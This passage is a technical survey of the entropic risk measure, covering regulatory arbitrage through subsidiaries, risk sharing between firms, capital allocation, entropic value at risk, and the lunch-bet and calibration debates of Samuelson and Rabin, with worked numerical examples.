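Tsanakas concludes that a firm can always save capital by splitting its portfolio further, however far it has already split it. This remains true under his own alternative measure, even when γ is very small. To limit splitting, he proposes a fixed cost c for each subsidiary. If γ is small, the firm then stops at the largest number of subsidiaries n for which n(n − 1) is at most γVar(L)/(2c).

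For the ten loans to one borrower and a cost of 1 per subsidiary, this approximation gives seven subsidiaries. The exact answer is ten, because going from nine to ten saves 1.12 but an eleventh would save only 0.85. For the single loan, a second subsidiary would save only 0.41, which is less than it costs. *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) replaces the fixed cost with a general cost function and notes that splitting stops if the total cost grows without limit as the number of subsidiaries increases.

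Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, defines regulatory arbitrage as the difference between the requirement for a whole loss and the lowest total requirement that splitting it can achieve. A risk measure is free of regulatory arbitrage if this difference is zero for every loss. The arbitrage is limited if the difference is always finite, unlimited if it is infinite for some losses, and infinite if it is infinite for all of them. Wang proves that law-invariant convex measures allow at most limited arbitrage, and are free of it only if they are coherent.

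For the entropic measure, the arbitrage, meaning the greatest possible saving from dividing a loss among subsidiaries, is exactly e_γ(L) − E[L]. Each subsidiary's requirement is at least its expected loss, so no division can bring the total below E[L]. The arbitrage is 0.70 for the single loan and 529.9 for ten loans to one borrower. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (2020) reports that its family of measures also permits only limited arbitrage. These measures subtract an allowance from expected shortfall at each level and take the highest result.

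Value at risk is much easier to exploit. At Solvency II's level of 0.5%, the loan needs capital of 100. Suppose one subsidiary bears the loss if the borrower defaults in the first half of the year and another bears it if the default comes in the second half, with default equally likely in each. Each subsidiary then has a 0.5% chance of a loss, so neither needs any capital. In *The Var at Risk*, Galichon (2010) proves that a holding company that can create as many subsidiaries as it needs can always reduce its total value at risk to zero by dividing its losses among them in a similar way.

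If subsidiaries can also bet against each other, the total requirement can fall without limit. Suppose a group has 201 subsidiaries, each assigned one of 201 equally likely events, exactly one of which will occur. Each subsidiary loses 200m if its own event occurs and gains m otherwise, so the bets cancel out within the group. But each subsidiary's probability of loss is 1 in 201, just under 0.5%, so its value at risk is −m. The bets therefore reduce the group's total requirement by 201m, and m can be any amount. This is why Wang's classification puts value at risk in the infinite category. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) finds that, under rules based on value at risk, a group with enough subentities can reduce its total requirement to the level it would have if the best case were certain.

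Under the entropic measure, splitting saves capital because the supervisor gives every new subsidiary the full risk tolerance of 1/γ. If the supervisor instead divides the tolerance among the n subsidiaries, each has risk aversion nγ, and the total is

n·e_{nγ}(L/n) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] = e_γ(L).

Equal splitting then does not reduce the requirement. A supervisor can ensure this by setting each firm's tolerance at a fixed share of its capital, as long as the subsidiaries divide the parent's capital between them. Applying the measure to the whole group would have the same effect. Tsanakas's conclusion is therefore a strong objection to using one fixed γ for every legal entity, but not to every use of the entropic measure.

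### Sharing losses between firms

Separate firms have separate risk tolerances, and they can reduce their total requirement by trading. Suppose two firms have tolerances t₁ and t₂, so that their risk aversions are 1/t₁ and 1/t₂, and divide a loss L into L₁ and L₂. The lowest total requirement over all possible divisions is the inf-convolution of the two risk measures.

The dual form gives the answer in a few lines. For any model Q, each firm's requirement is at least its expected loss under Q less its penalty. Adding the two inequalities gives

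e_{1/t₁}(L₁) + e_{1/t₂}(L₂) ≥ E_Q[L] − (t₁ + t₂) H(Q|P).

Taking the highest value over Q turns the right side into the entropic requirement for the whole loss with tolerance T = t₁ + t₂, so no division can have a lower total requirement. If each firm takes the fraction tᵢ/T of the loss, its requirement is tᵢ log E[exp(L/T)], and the two requirements add up to this minimum. So tolerances add, and the best division is proportional to them. Barrieu and El Karoui prove the same rule for any family of convex measures that differ only in risk tolerance. More generally, the penalty function of an inf-convolution is the sum of the firms' penalty functions.

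Suppose the first firm has a tolerance of 100 and the second has 300, and the first holds ten loans to one borrower. The first firm's requirement is 539.9. If the second firm held all ten loans, its requirement would be 71.8. The best division assigns 250 of the possible loss of 1,000 to the first firm and 750 to the second. Their requirements are then 10.6 and 31.8, or 42.4 in total. With an equal division, the total would be 103.2.

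The division of the loss does not determine the price. The first firm would pay up to 529.3 to pass on three quarters of the loans, because its requirement would fall by that amount. The second would take them on for anything above 31.8. Because the measure is cash additive, payments between the firms change each firm's requirement but not the total. A division is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that neither firm can gain without harming the other, exactly when it gives the lowest total. If the total could fall, the firms could divide the saving so that both gained.

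Before the trade, the first firm's tilted default probability was 99.6%, while the second firm had no loans and used 1%. After the trade, each firm's loss divided by its own tolerance is L/T, so both have the same tilted model and put the default probability at 11.0%. Neither has a reason to trade further once the two probabilities agree.

If both firms used the same coherent measure, such as expected shortfall at the same level, they could not reduce the total this way, because coherent measures are subadditive.

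### Large pools

Knispel, Laeven and Svindland (2016), in *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools*, study risk sharing combined with pooling. They credit Karl Borch with the seminal work on risk sharing. In their model, n people with the same utility function each bring an independent risk and share the total. Equal shares are Pareto optimal because, for a concave utility function, the members' average utility never exceeds the utility of the average payoff.

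With exponential utility, each member bears (L₁ + … + L_n)/n. Additivity and the scaling identity give a requirement per member of

n·e_γ(L/n) = e_{γ/n}(L).

This is the total that n subsidiaries need for one loss. The pool has risk aversion γ/n, because its risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. Knispel and colleagues compare this result with Föllmer and Knispel's, in which a single firm holds all the contracts and its γ does not change. The table shows the effect of both arrangements on ten loans, with γ = 0.01 for every firm.

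| Loans | Who holds them | Total requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten to one borrower | One firm | 539.9 |
| Ten to one borrower | Ten firms, one loan each | 17.0 |
| Ten to independent borrowers | One firm | 17.0 |
| Ten to independent borrowers | Ten firms, one loan each | 17.0 |
| Ten to independent borrowers | Ten firms, a tenth of every loan each | 10.5 |

The excess over the expected loss is about γσ²/(2n) per member. It falls like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n that Föllmer and Knispel found for expected shortfall. For a pool of 100 members, the requirement per member is 1.005.

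Knispel and colleagues prove that the same rate applies to other smooth utility functions, under conditions on the risk's fourth moment and the utility's curvature. The limit then contains the local risk aversion at the member's expected wealth instead of γ. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 200 has expected wealth of 199 after taking on the loan, so the excess is about 99/(2 × 199 × n). With ten members this is 0.025, compared with 0.38 for a person who bears the loan alone.

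These results require the members' losses to be independent. If all ten members lend to the same borrower, the average of their losses is L, and each member still needs 1.70.

They also depend on whether γ represents risk aversion or distrust of the model. Suppose the members are risk-neutral and trust that the loans are independent, but doubt the default probability, which is the same for every loan. The penalty for using a different probability is 100 times the relative entropy for a single loan. Whatever the probability, a member's share of the pool has the same expected loss as one loan, so the penalised worst case is 1.70 for a pool of any size. For risk-averse members with the same doubts, Knispel and colleagues show that the cost per member approaches this penalised worst case as the pool grows, so sharing eventually removes the part due to risk aversion but not the part due to the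 shared doubt. The entropic measure gives a lower figure for the pool because it applies the penalty to the joint model of all the loans, so changing the default probability of n loans incurs n times the penalty for one.

### Allocating the requirement within a firm

A firm that holds capital against its total loss often wants to attribute part of that capital to each business line, for example to compare their profits with the capital they use. If the lines lose L₁, …, L_n and L is their total, the natural charge for line i is its marginal contribution, the rate at which the requirement rises as the line grows. For the entropic measure, this is

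E[Lᵢ exp(γL)] / E[exp(γL)],

or the line's expected loss under the tilted model.

The marginal contributions add up to the expected total loss under the tilted model. If the firm's only position is the loan, divided between two lines, they add up to 2.67, but the requirement is 1.70. The difference of 0.97 is the relative entropy penalty. There would be no difference under a positively homogeneous measure, because differentiating ρ(λL) = λρ(L) with respect to λ at λ = 1 shows that the marginal contributions add up to ρ(L). This result is Euler's rule, and it does not apply to the entropic measure because that measure does not satisfy ρ(λL) = λρ(L).

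The excess comes from the terms in the cumulant expansion that grow faster than the position. The requirement contains γ/2 times the variance of L, which grows with the square of the position, so the marginal contributions together contain twice as much, γ times the variance. They contain three times as much of the next term, which grows with the cube.

Tsanakas proposes an allocation based on the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in game theory. Suppose the firm builds up its whole portfolio in proportion, from nothing to full size. The charge for each line is its average marginal contribution along the way:

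Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[Lᵢ exp(sγL)] / E[exp(sγL)] ds.

At each s, the lines' marginal contributions add up to the derivative of e_γ(sL) with respect to s. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives e_γ(L) − e_γ(0) = e_γ(L), so the charges add up to the requirement. For the loan, the marginal contribution rises from 1.00 at s = 0 to 1.64 at s = 0.5 and 2.67 at s = 1, and its average over s is 1.70. Since s multiplies γ in the formula, averaging over portfolio size is the same as averaging over risk aversion from 0 to γ.

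The Aumann–Shapley method charges independent lines exactly what each would need by itself. If line A holds two loans to one borrower and line B holds a single loan to an independent borrower, the charges are 6.19 and 1.70. The marginal contributions are 13.89 and 2.67, and scaling them down proportionally to the total of 7.90 would give charges of 6.62 and 1.27. Line B would then pay less than it needs alone, only because an unrelated line had taken a concentrated risk.

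A line that hedges the firm's risk receives a credit. If line A holds the loan and line B has bought insurance that pays 50 on default, the firm can lose only 50 and its requirement is 0.65. Line A's charge is 1.29 and line B's is −0.65.

When lines are exposed to the same borrower, each can be charged more than its separate requirement. If two lines each hold one loan to that borrower, the requirement is 1.70 for each line separately but 6.19 for the two together, so each is charged 3.10. The manager of either line would gain from moving it to a separate company. Tsanakas notes that under a coherent measure the Aumann–Shapley charge never exceeds a line's separate requirement, so this incentive does not arise.

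The charges are consistent with optimal sharing between firms. If the two firms with tolerances of 100 and 300 treated themselves as one group with a tolerance of 400, the Aumann–Shapley charges for their shares of the ten loans would be 10.6 and 31.8, the same amounts that they need separately after the trade.

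## Can positive homogeneity be restored, and what is lost?

The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous because the expected loss under each model grows with the position, while the penalty on the model does not. One remedy is to drop the penalty and allow only models whose relative entropy with respect to P is within a fixed budget c:

ρ_c(L) = sup{ E_Q[L] : H(Q|P) ≤ c }.

The set of allowed models does not depend on L. Doubling a position doubles its expected loss under each model, so the requirement doubles too. This is the coherent entropic measure, also called entropic value at risk. Its requirement per contract falls as a pool of independent contracts grows.

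### A budget instead of a penalty

Föllmer and Knispel give a formula that links the two measures:

ρ_c(L) = min over γ > 0 of { c/γ + e_γ(L) }.

To prove it, take any model Q within the budget. The dual form of the entropic measure implies that, for every γ,

E_Q[L] ≤ e_γ(L) + H(Q|P)/γ ≤ e_γ(L) + c/γ,

so ρ_c(L) is at most the minimum. The tilted model turns the left-hand inequality into an equality. Its relative entropy rises continuously from zero as γ rises. If it equals c at some value γ_c, both inequalities are equalities there, and the tilted model's expected loss is the minimum.

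For the loan that loses 100 with probability 1%, let c = log 20 ≈ 2.996. The sum c/γ + e_γ(L) is 301.3 at γ = 0.01, 78.0 at γ = 0.05 and 84.0 at γ = 0.1. Its minimum is 76.8, at γ = 0.058, where the tilted default probability is 76.8%.

The formula also shows what happens to γ when the position changes size. By the scaling identity,

c/γ + e_γ(λL) = λ{ c/(λγ) + e_{λγ}(L) }.

Minimising over γ is the same as minimising over λγ, so ρ_c(λL) = λρ_c(L), and the best γ for the larger position is γ_c/λ. For ten loans to one borrower, the best γ is 0.0058 instead of 0.058. The risk tolerance 1/γ therefore grows in proportion to the position, which removes the extra charge for size. Because c has no units, the supervisor no longer has to choose an amount of money and keep it up to date.

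One can also recover the entropic measure from the coherent one, by finding the worst model at each level of relative entropy and then choosing the level:

e_γ(L) = max over c of { ρ_c(L) − c/γ }.

With γ = 0.01, the best c is 0.0097 for one loan and 4.56 for ten loans to the same borrower. Fixing γ therefore allows more extreme models for larger positions, while fixing c allows the same models whatever the position's size.

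### The Chernoff bound

The earlier bound on the probability of large losses, called the Chernoff inequality, leads to the same measure. For any γ above 0, it is

P(L ≥ x) ≤ exp(−γ(x − e_γ(L))).

The right side equals α when x = e_γ(L) + (1/γ) log(1/α). The probability of losing more than this x is therefore at most α, so x is an upper bound on value at risk at level α. Every γ gives such a bound, and the lowest of them is

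EVaR_α(L) = inf over γ > 0 of { e_γ(L) + (1/γ) log(1/α) }.

This is ρ_c(L) with c = −log α. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it as entropic value at risk in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) and showed that it is also an upper bound on expected shortfall. In *Entropic Risk Measures* (2011), Knispel and Föllmer studied it as a coherent version of the entropic measure and connected it with large deviations, the theory of how fast the probabilities of rare events fall.

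Ahmadi-Javid first proved that the two definitions agree for bounded losses and, in an addendum the same year, extended the proof to losses for which E[exp(γL)] is finite for every γ. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) extended it to losses for which this expectation is finite only for γ near zero.

For a normal loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum to minimise is c/γ + μ + γσ²/2. The minimum is at γ = √(2c)/σ, which gives a requirement of μ + σ√(2c). At the 5% level this is 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 for value at risk and 2.06 for expected shortfall. The true probability of a loss above the entropic value at risk is only about 0.7%, so the Chernoff bound is far from exact. For normal losses, all three measures equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti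 (2017) point out in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, so choosing between them only means choosing the level.

### Why the requirement is so much higher than expected shortfall

For the loan, the difference is much larger.

| Level α | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Entropic value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 27.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 5 | 49.9 |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 64.1 |
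| 5% | 0 | 20 | 76.8 |
| 2% | 0 | 50 | 91.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the 5% level, expected shortfall limits the multiple applied to any probability to 20, so the default probability can't exceed 20%. Entropic value at risk instead limits the relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of that multiple under the alternative model, to log 20, or about 3.00. Its worst model multiplies the default probability by 76.8 and the repayment probability by 0.23. This model stays within the limit because the negative logarithm for repayment offsets part of the large one for default. The worst model for expected shortfall has a relative entropy of only 0.43.

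Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler give another explanation. Expected shortfall depends only on the worst 5% of cases, while entropic value at risk depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the loan loses 100 with probability 1%, breaks even with probability 4% and gains G with probability 95%. Expected shortfall is 20 for every positive G. Entropic value at risk falls from 76.8 with no gain to 58.3 when G is 100, 28.0 when it is 1,000 and 21.1 when it is 10,000. When G is very large, putting even a little probability on the gain greatly lowers a model's expected loss, so the worst model ends up close to the one that expected shortfall uses.

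Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti consider this sensitivity an advantage. If one position never loses more than another and sometimes loses less, its entropic value at risk is strictly lower, provided the worse position reaches its largest loss with probability below α. Expected shortfall can be the same for both. A supervisor may disagree, since a gain in good years does not make up for a default in a bad one. But the credit for gains is limited, because the requirement never falls below expected shortfall.

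If the largest possible loss has probability α or more, entropic value at risk equals that loss, because the model that makes it certain has relative entropy −log P(L = max L), which is within the budget of −log α. For the loan, this happens at every level of 1% or below. Lowering α further then has no effect, and neither does changing the gains in the other outcomes.

A budget c that makes sense as a tail probability can be far too large as a measure of distrust of P. Breuer and Csiszár interpret the worst expected loss over a set of plausible models as a measure of model risk. But a default probability of 76.8% is not plausible for a lender with any records. If it were true, each loan would multiply the likelihood ratio in its favour by a geometric average of about 20, so a handful of loans would show that P was wrong. A lender with records of a hundred loans could choose c = 0.03, so that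 the total evidence allowed across all hundred is the same as for a single loan at the 5% level. The worst default probability is then 4.3% and the requirement is 4.3. The corresponding α is 97%, which no one would choose as a probability of insolvency.

### Computation

Entropic value at risk keeps one practical benefit of the log-moment formula. If a portfolio contains independent losses L₁, …, L_n, then

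ρ_c(L₁ + … + L_n) = min over γ of { c/γ + e_γ(L₁) + … + e_γ(L_n) }.

For 20 independent loans of different sizes, each trial value of γ requires 20 short calculations. Calculating expected shortfall exactly requires the distribution of the total, which can take over a million values. Ahmadi-Javid used this kind of structure to solve optimisation problems that are intractable with expected shortfall.

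With historical or simulated data, the usual linear program for minimising expected shortfall needs more variables and constraints as the sample grows. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that the problem for entropic value at risk is smooth and convex, and that its size does not depend on the sample. In their tests, the two approaches generally took similar times, but the entropic one was faster for larger samples. In one real case, it produced portfolios with better expected returns and better value at risk at high confidence levels.

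### Keeping some of the charge for size

Restoring homogeneity also removes the limit on the size of an acceptable position, which is why Föllmer and Weber find coherence less compelling than convexity.

The truncated entropic measure is a compromise that uses both the penalty and the budget:

e_{γ,c}(L) = sup{ E_Q[L] − (1/γ)H(Q|P) : H(Q|P) ≤ c }.

Föllmer and Knispel prove that the worst model is the one tilted by the smaller of γ and γ_c. Among models with relative entropy a, a tilted model with some parameter β(a) has the highest expected loss. Increasing a raises this expected loss at the rate 1/β(a) and the penalty at the rate 1/γ. The expected loss minus the penalty therefore increases until β(a) reaches γ or a reaches its limit.

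If γ is at most γ_c, the budget has no effect and the requirement is e_γ(L). If γ is larger, the requirement is ρ_c(L) − c/γ. With γ = 0.01 and c = log 20, the budget starts to have an effect at about 5.8 loans to one borrower.

| Loans to one borrower | Entropic | Truncated | Coherent entropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 383.9 |
| 10 | 539.9 | 468.1 | 767.7 |
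| 100 | 9,539 | 7,378 | 7,677 |

The truncated requirement never exceeds either of the other two, and for ten loans it is lower than both. The requirement per loan rises with size but levels off at 76.8 instead of 100. This keeps the low charge for a small position and much of the charge for concentration, but a supervisor has to choose both γ and c.

Laeven and Stadje (2013), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, combine the two ideas differently. An entropy coherent measure takes the highest entropic requirement over a set M of reference models:

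ρ(L) = sup over Q in M of e_{Q,γ}(L),

where e_{Q,γ} is the entropic measure with Q in place of P. An entropy convex measure also subtracts a penalty for each reference model. Despite its name, an entropy coherent measure is usually not coherent, because γ is still fixed.

In a talk on this work, Laeven (2011) took M to be the set of models behind expected shortfall. At the 5% level, the resulting measure is the same as Tsanakas's alternative measure, and the loan's default probability can be up to 20% without penalty. With γ = 0.01, the requirement is 100 log(0.8 + 0.2e), or 29.5. For ten loans to one borrower it is 839.1, or 83.9 per loan. Using the set M protects against a wrong default probability, while γ makes the requirement per loan rise with the size of the exposure.

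These classes also arise from a generalisation of de Finetti's result on means. Suppose a person measures how bad each loss L is with an increasing function φ, takes the highest expected value of φ(L) over the models in M, and converts it back to money with φ⁻¹. Under technical conditions, the resulting risk measure is cash additive only if φ is linear or exponential, and it is then entropy coherent. If the person also multiplies each model's expected value by a factor β(Q) of at most 1, then with an exponential φ the factor becomes a penalty of (1/γ) log(1/β(Q)), and the measure is entropy convex.

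### Portfolio choice under the two versions

*Entropic risk measures and their comparative statics in portfolio selection* (Brandtner, Kürsten and Rischau, 2018) compares investment decisions under the convex and coherent entropic risk measures. With one risky and one risk-free asset, the coherent measure leads to an all-or-nothing decision, while the convex measure leads to a mix of the two assets.

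Suppose each unit of the risky asset has a normal excess return with mean 5 and standard deviation 20. Under the coherent measure at the 5% level, x units have a risk of x(−5 + 2.45 × 20), or 44x. This is lowest at zero, so the investor buys nothing. If the mean return were above 49, the investor would buy as much as possible. Every positively homogeneous measure has this all-or-nothing property, because the risk of x units is x times the risk of one. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.01, the risk is −5x + 2x², which is lowest at 1.25 units.

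With two risky assets, neither parameter reliably measures risk aversion. Brandtner and colleagues find that an investor with a higher risk parameter may put more into the riskier asset. For example, suppose a safer asset is equally likely to lose 100 or break even. A riskier asset loses 90 in the first case and is equally likely to gain or lose 100 in the second. An investor with γ = 0.01 puts 26% of the portfolio into the riskier asset, and one with γ = 0.02 puts in 32%, because a higher γ gives more weight to the first case, where the riskier asset does better. The coherent version gives the same two portfolios at levels of about 90% and 74%, so the more cautious investor, at 74%, again holds more of the riskier asset.

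The two versions differ when the investor also faces an independent, unavoidable risk, such as uncertain income. Brandtner and colleagues find that this background risk has no effect on the risky investment under the convex version and always increases it under the coherent version. Economists usually expect background risk to make people invest more cautiously.

The convex result follows from additivity, because the background risk adds the same amount to every portfolio's requirement. Under the coherent version, if the investor above takes on an unrelated normal background risk with mean zero and standard deviation 100, the risk of x units becomes −5x + 2.45√(400x² + 10,000), which is lowest at 0.51 units instead of zero. The coherent version restores homogeneity by adjusting γ to the size of the total position. The background risk makes that position larger, so the best γ falls and the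 investor behaves as if more tolerant of risk.

### Additivity, time and heavy tails

Two independent loans need 94.9 of capital together under the coherent measure at the 5% level, compared with 153.5 separately. This is an advantage if pooling should reduce capital, but an insurer can no longer price a new independent contract without looking at its other contracts. Here the first loan needs 76.8, while the second adds only 18.1. The coherent measure also lacks the recursion that lets the entropic measure evaluate a loss one period at a time.

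Heavy tails remain a problem for both versions, though slightly less for the coherent one. Because the coherent version minimises over γ, it requires E[exp(γL)] to be finite only for some positive γ, not for one chosen in advance. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 120 has an infinite entropic requirement at γ = 0.01, but its entropic value at risk at the 5% level is 689. Both measures are infinite for lognormal and Pareto losses.

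Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, remove this restriction by replacing relative entropy with Rényi entropy, which limits a power of the density dQ/dP instead of the average of its logarithm. For an order p of at least 1, their measure is

min over t of { t + (1/α)^(1/p) · E[((L − t)⁺)^p]^(1/p) },

where (L − t)⁺ is the part of the loss above t. With p = 1 this is expected shortfall, and as p grows it approaches entropic value at risk. It is coherent for every p and needs only a finite p-th moment. With p = 2, the loan's requirement at the 5% level is 44.4, between 20 and 76.8. For a Pareto loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, it is 5.13, compared with 4.07 for expected shortfall and infinity for both entropic measures. However, the formula no longer splits into one term per loss when losses are independent, so the computational shortcut disappears.

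Zou (2026), in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, lets the confidence level vary with the size of the loss. A supervisor could then be strict about moderate losses and less strict about extreme ones. But Zou proves that the measure is convex and cash additive only if the level is constant. With a varying level, an extra sure loss of 10 may raise the measure by less than 10, so the measure is no longer the smallest sure amount of capital that makes a position acceptable.

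## How does the entropic measure rank and size risky choices?

Because the entropic measure is cash additive, adding sure wealth lowers the measure of every position by the same amount. A person who always chooses the position with the lowest e_γ(L) therefore makes the same choices at any level of wealth.

Consider a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth w accepts it if (w − 100)(w + 110) exceeds w², which means that w must be above 1,100. A person with exponential utility accepts it if

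½ exp(100γ) + ½ exp(−110γ) < 1,

which means that γ must be below 0.00091. Wealth does not appear in this condition, and independent background risks make no difference either.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) describes how he offered some lunch colleagues an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. He proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth within some range, they should also refuse any sequence of independent bets that keeps their wealth within that range. Whatever the results of the first 99 bets, such a person would rather skip the hundredth. The 99th then becomes the last bet, so they would skip it too, and the same reasoning applies to each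 earlier bet.

With exponential utility, a person who refuses the bet at one level of wealth refuses it at every level, so Samuelson's condition always holds. Additivity also proves directly that the person accepts either any number of independent copies or none, because the measure of n copies is n times the measure of one and so has the same sign.

For the lunch bet, let y = exp(100γ). The person is indifferent to the bet if y + 1/y² = 2. The solution above 1 is the golden ratio, 1.618, which gives γ = 0.0048. With γ = 0.01, the measure is 35.5 for one bet and 3,554 for a hundred, so the person would pay 3,554 to avoid the hundred bets. Yet the hundred bets have an expected gain of 5,000, and the chance of losing any money on them is about 1 in 2,300. The person would pay this much because the coin lands against them 95% of the time under the tilted model.

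Samuelson suggested that his colleague really wanted to subdivide the risk by taking a hundred bets, each one hundredth the size. By the scaling identity, their total measure is e_{γ/100}(L), which is −48.9 when γ = 0.01. The person would value these bets together at 48.9, almost their full expected gain of 50.

Critics have found utility functions for which the colleague's answer is rational. Whelan (2024) recounts in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel, and separately Nielsen, used functions with a kink. Suppose each unit of wealth below the current level counts 2.5 times as much as each unit above it. One lunch bet is then worth 100 − 125 = −25, but two are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25. Samuelson had dismissed such kinks as a quibble, because a gift of a dollar would move the person off the kink. In this example,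 the gift would have to be 34 to make the single bet acceptable.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued more broadly that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite usual. According to Whelan, Ross's conditions include a limit on the utility a person can lose and no limit on the utility a person can gain. Exponential utility violates both conditions.

Whelan finds that Samuelson's conclusion holds in a stronger form if risk aversion falls as wealth rises, which is the usual assumption in economics. Some people then accept one bet but refuse two. With the utility function −1/W, where W is wealth, a person needs wealth of at least 401 to accept one lunch bet and 1,103 to accept eleven. Much of the increase arises because eleven bets can lose 1,100, and under this function no gain makes up for a chance of ending with nothing.

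Whelan's general proof approximates utility by a quadratic function. For exponential utility, the same approximation implies that a person who is indifferent to one bet would refuse two. This contradicts additivity, so the terms the approximation omits are as large as the effect. For the utility function −1/W, one can prove without approximation that anyone who refuses one bet also refuses n. The function 1/W is the integral of exp(−aW) over all positive a. If one bet multiplies the expected value of exp(−aW) by m, then n bets multiply it by mⁿ. Since mⁿ − 1 is at least n(m − 1), the loss of expected utility from n bets is at least n times the loss from one.

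People may accept the hundred bets because they judge risk by the chance of losing anything. In an experiment reported in *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business graduate students judged gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. They recognised that the standard deviation of the total rises with the number of plays, but their judgements of risk followed the anticipated probability of a loss. Samuelson warned that always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off can produce cycles, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

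### Rabin's calibration argument

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, drew the opposite lesson from Samuelson's theorem. He considered it "crazy" to refuse a hundred lunch bets, and concluded that diminishing marginal utility can't be why people refuse a single one.

Under exponential utility, someone who refuses a bet with an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 must have a γ above 0.00091. If the possible loss is 1,000, still with an even chance, the loss alone contributes at least ½ exp(0.91), or 1.24, to the average weight. An acceptable position has an average weight of at most 1, so this person refuses the larger bet even if the possible gain is a billion. They also refuse any bet with an even chance of losing more than (log 2)/γ, which is at most 763, regardless of the possible gain.

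Rabin showed that every concave utility function has a similar problem if the person refuses the small bet at all levels of wealth. Refusing it at wealth W means that the 110 units above W are worth no more in total than the 100 units below it. A unit at W + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a unit at W − 100, and since this holds at every W, marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh for every 210 units of wealth.

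Let the marginal utility at current wealth be 1. The utility of all possible gains, however large, is then at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

Marginal utility rises by at least a tenth for every 210 units lost, so losing 1,680 lowers utility by at least 2,401. No gain can therefore make up for an even chance of losing 1,680. Rabin's sharper calculation lowers the 1,680 to 1,000.

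Rabin credits an earlier example with constant absolute risk aversion to Bengt Hansson (1988). In it, a person indifferent between a sure 7 and an even chance of 0 or 21 prefers the sure 7 to any chance below about 38% of winning a prize, however large the prize. This is the lunch bet in a different form, since swapping the sure 7 for the gamble means an even chance of losing 7 or gaining 14.

### Replies to Rabin

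One reply is that people need not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000 refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, but would risk 500 for an equal chance of any gain above 1,000. With wealth of 2,000, the same person would accept the small bet. Rabin's theorem also has versions that assume refusal only over a limited range of wealth. If a risk-averse person refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 105 at any wealth below 350,000, then with wealth of 340,000 the person also refuses an even chance of losing 4,000 or gaining 635,670. The reply is not available to someone who uses the entropic measure, because a person who uses it and refuses a bet at one level of wealth must refuse it at every level.

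Rabin's own explanation was loss aversion, meaning that people dislike losses relative to their current position more than they like gains. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested it against other explanations. One of these is that people underweight a probability of one half when it applies to the better outcome. To control for this, they measured the probability that each subject treated as one half and offered the bet at that probability instead. They also distinguished between moving the subject's reference point and adding the same amount to the outcomes, which expected utility treats alike. They found that loss aversion explained the refusals, and that probability weighting and the curvature of utility did not contribute.

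Abandoning expected utility does not by itself avoid the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extended Rabin's argument to general alternatives to expected utility, though Bleichrodt and colleagues consider its assumptions about background risk implausible.

People may also evaluate a bet separately from the rest of their wealth, which economists call narrow framing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) gives the example of a person who always refuses to risk 1,000 for 1,050 but accepts an even chance of losing 20,000 or gaining 80,050.

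Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) argue in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that narrow framing is essential to any explanation of small-stakes risk aversion. They define the riskiness R of a bet as the risk tolerance 1/γ at which an exponential decision-maker is indifferent to it. For the bet that loses 100 or gains 110, R is 1,101. Suppose the person's other wealth is independent of the bet and has a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides. If its standard deviation is at least 1,557, accepting the bet lowers the probability of ending below any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less and considers total wealth should then accept.

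This is consistent with the fact that an entropic decision-maker ignores independent background risk. In the left tail of a Laplace distribution with scale s, the chance of ending below a level z is proportional to exp(z/s). Accepting a bet with gain X multiplies this chance by E[exp(−X/s)], which is at most 1 if s is at least R. But the entropic measure of the background risk is finite only if the decision-maker's risk tolerance is above s. If it is, the tolerance also exceeds R, so the decision-maker would accept the bet even without the background risk. Otherwise, the measure is infinite with and without the bet and cannot rank the two.

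Narrow framing does not help the entropic measure either, because additivity means that evaluating independent bets separately gives the same answers as evaluating them together. This is also an advantage. With any preferences other than constant absolute risk aversion, narrow framing can lead people to choose a combination that is worse in every respect than another available one, according to a result by Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that Mu and colleagues cite.

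The entropic measure therefore cannot describe people who refuse small favourable bets and accept large ones. An institution can still reasonably use it if γ is small enough to suit large risks, but the institution will then be almost risk-neutral towards small ones.

### The best size for a bet

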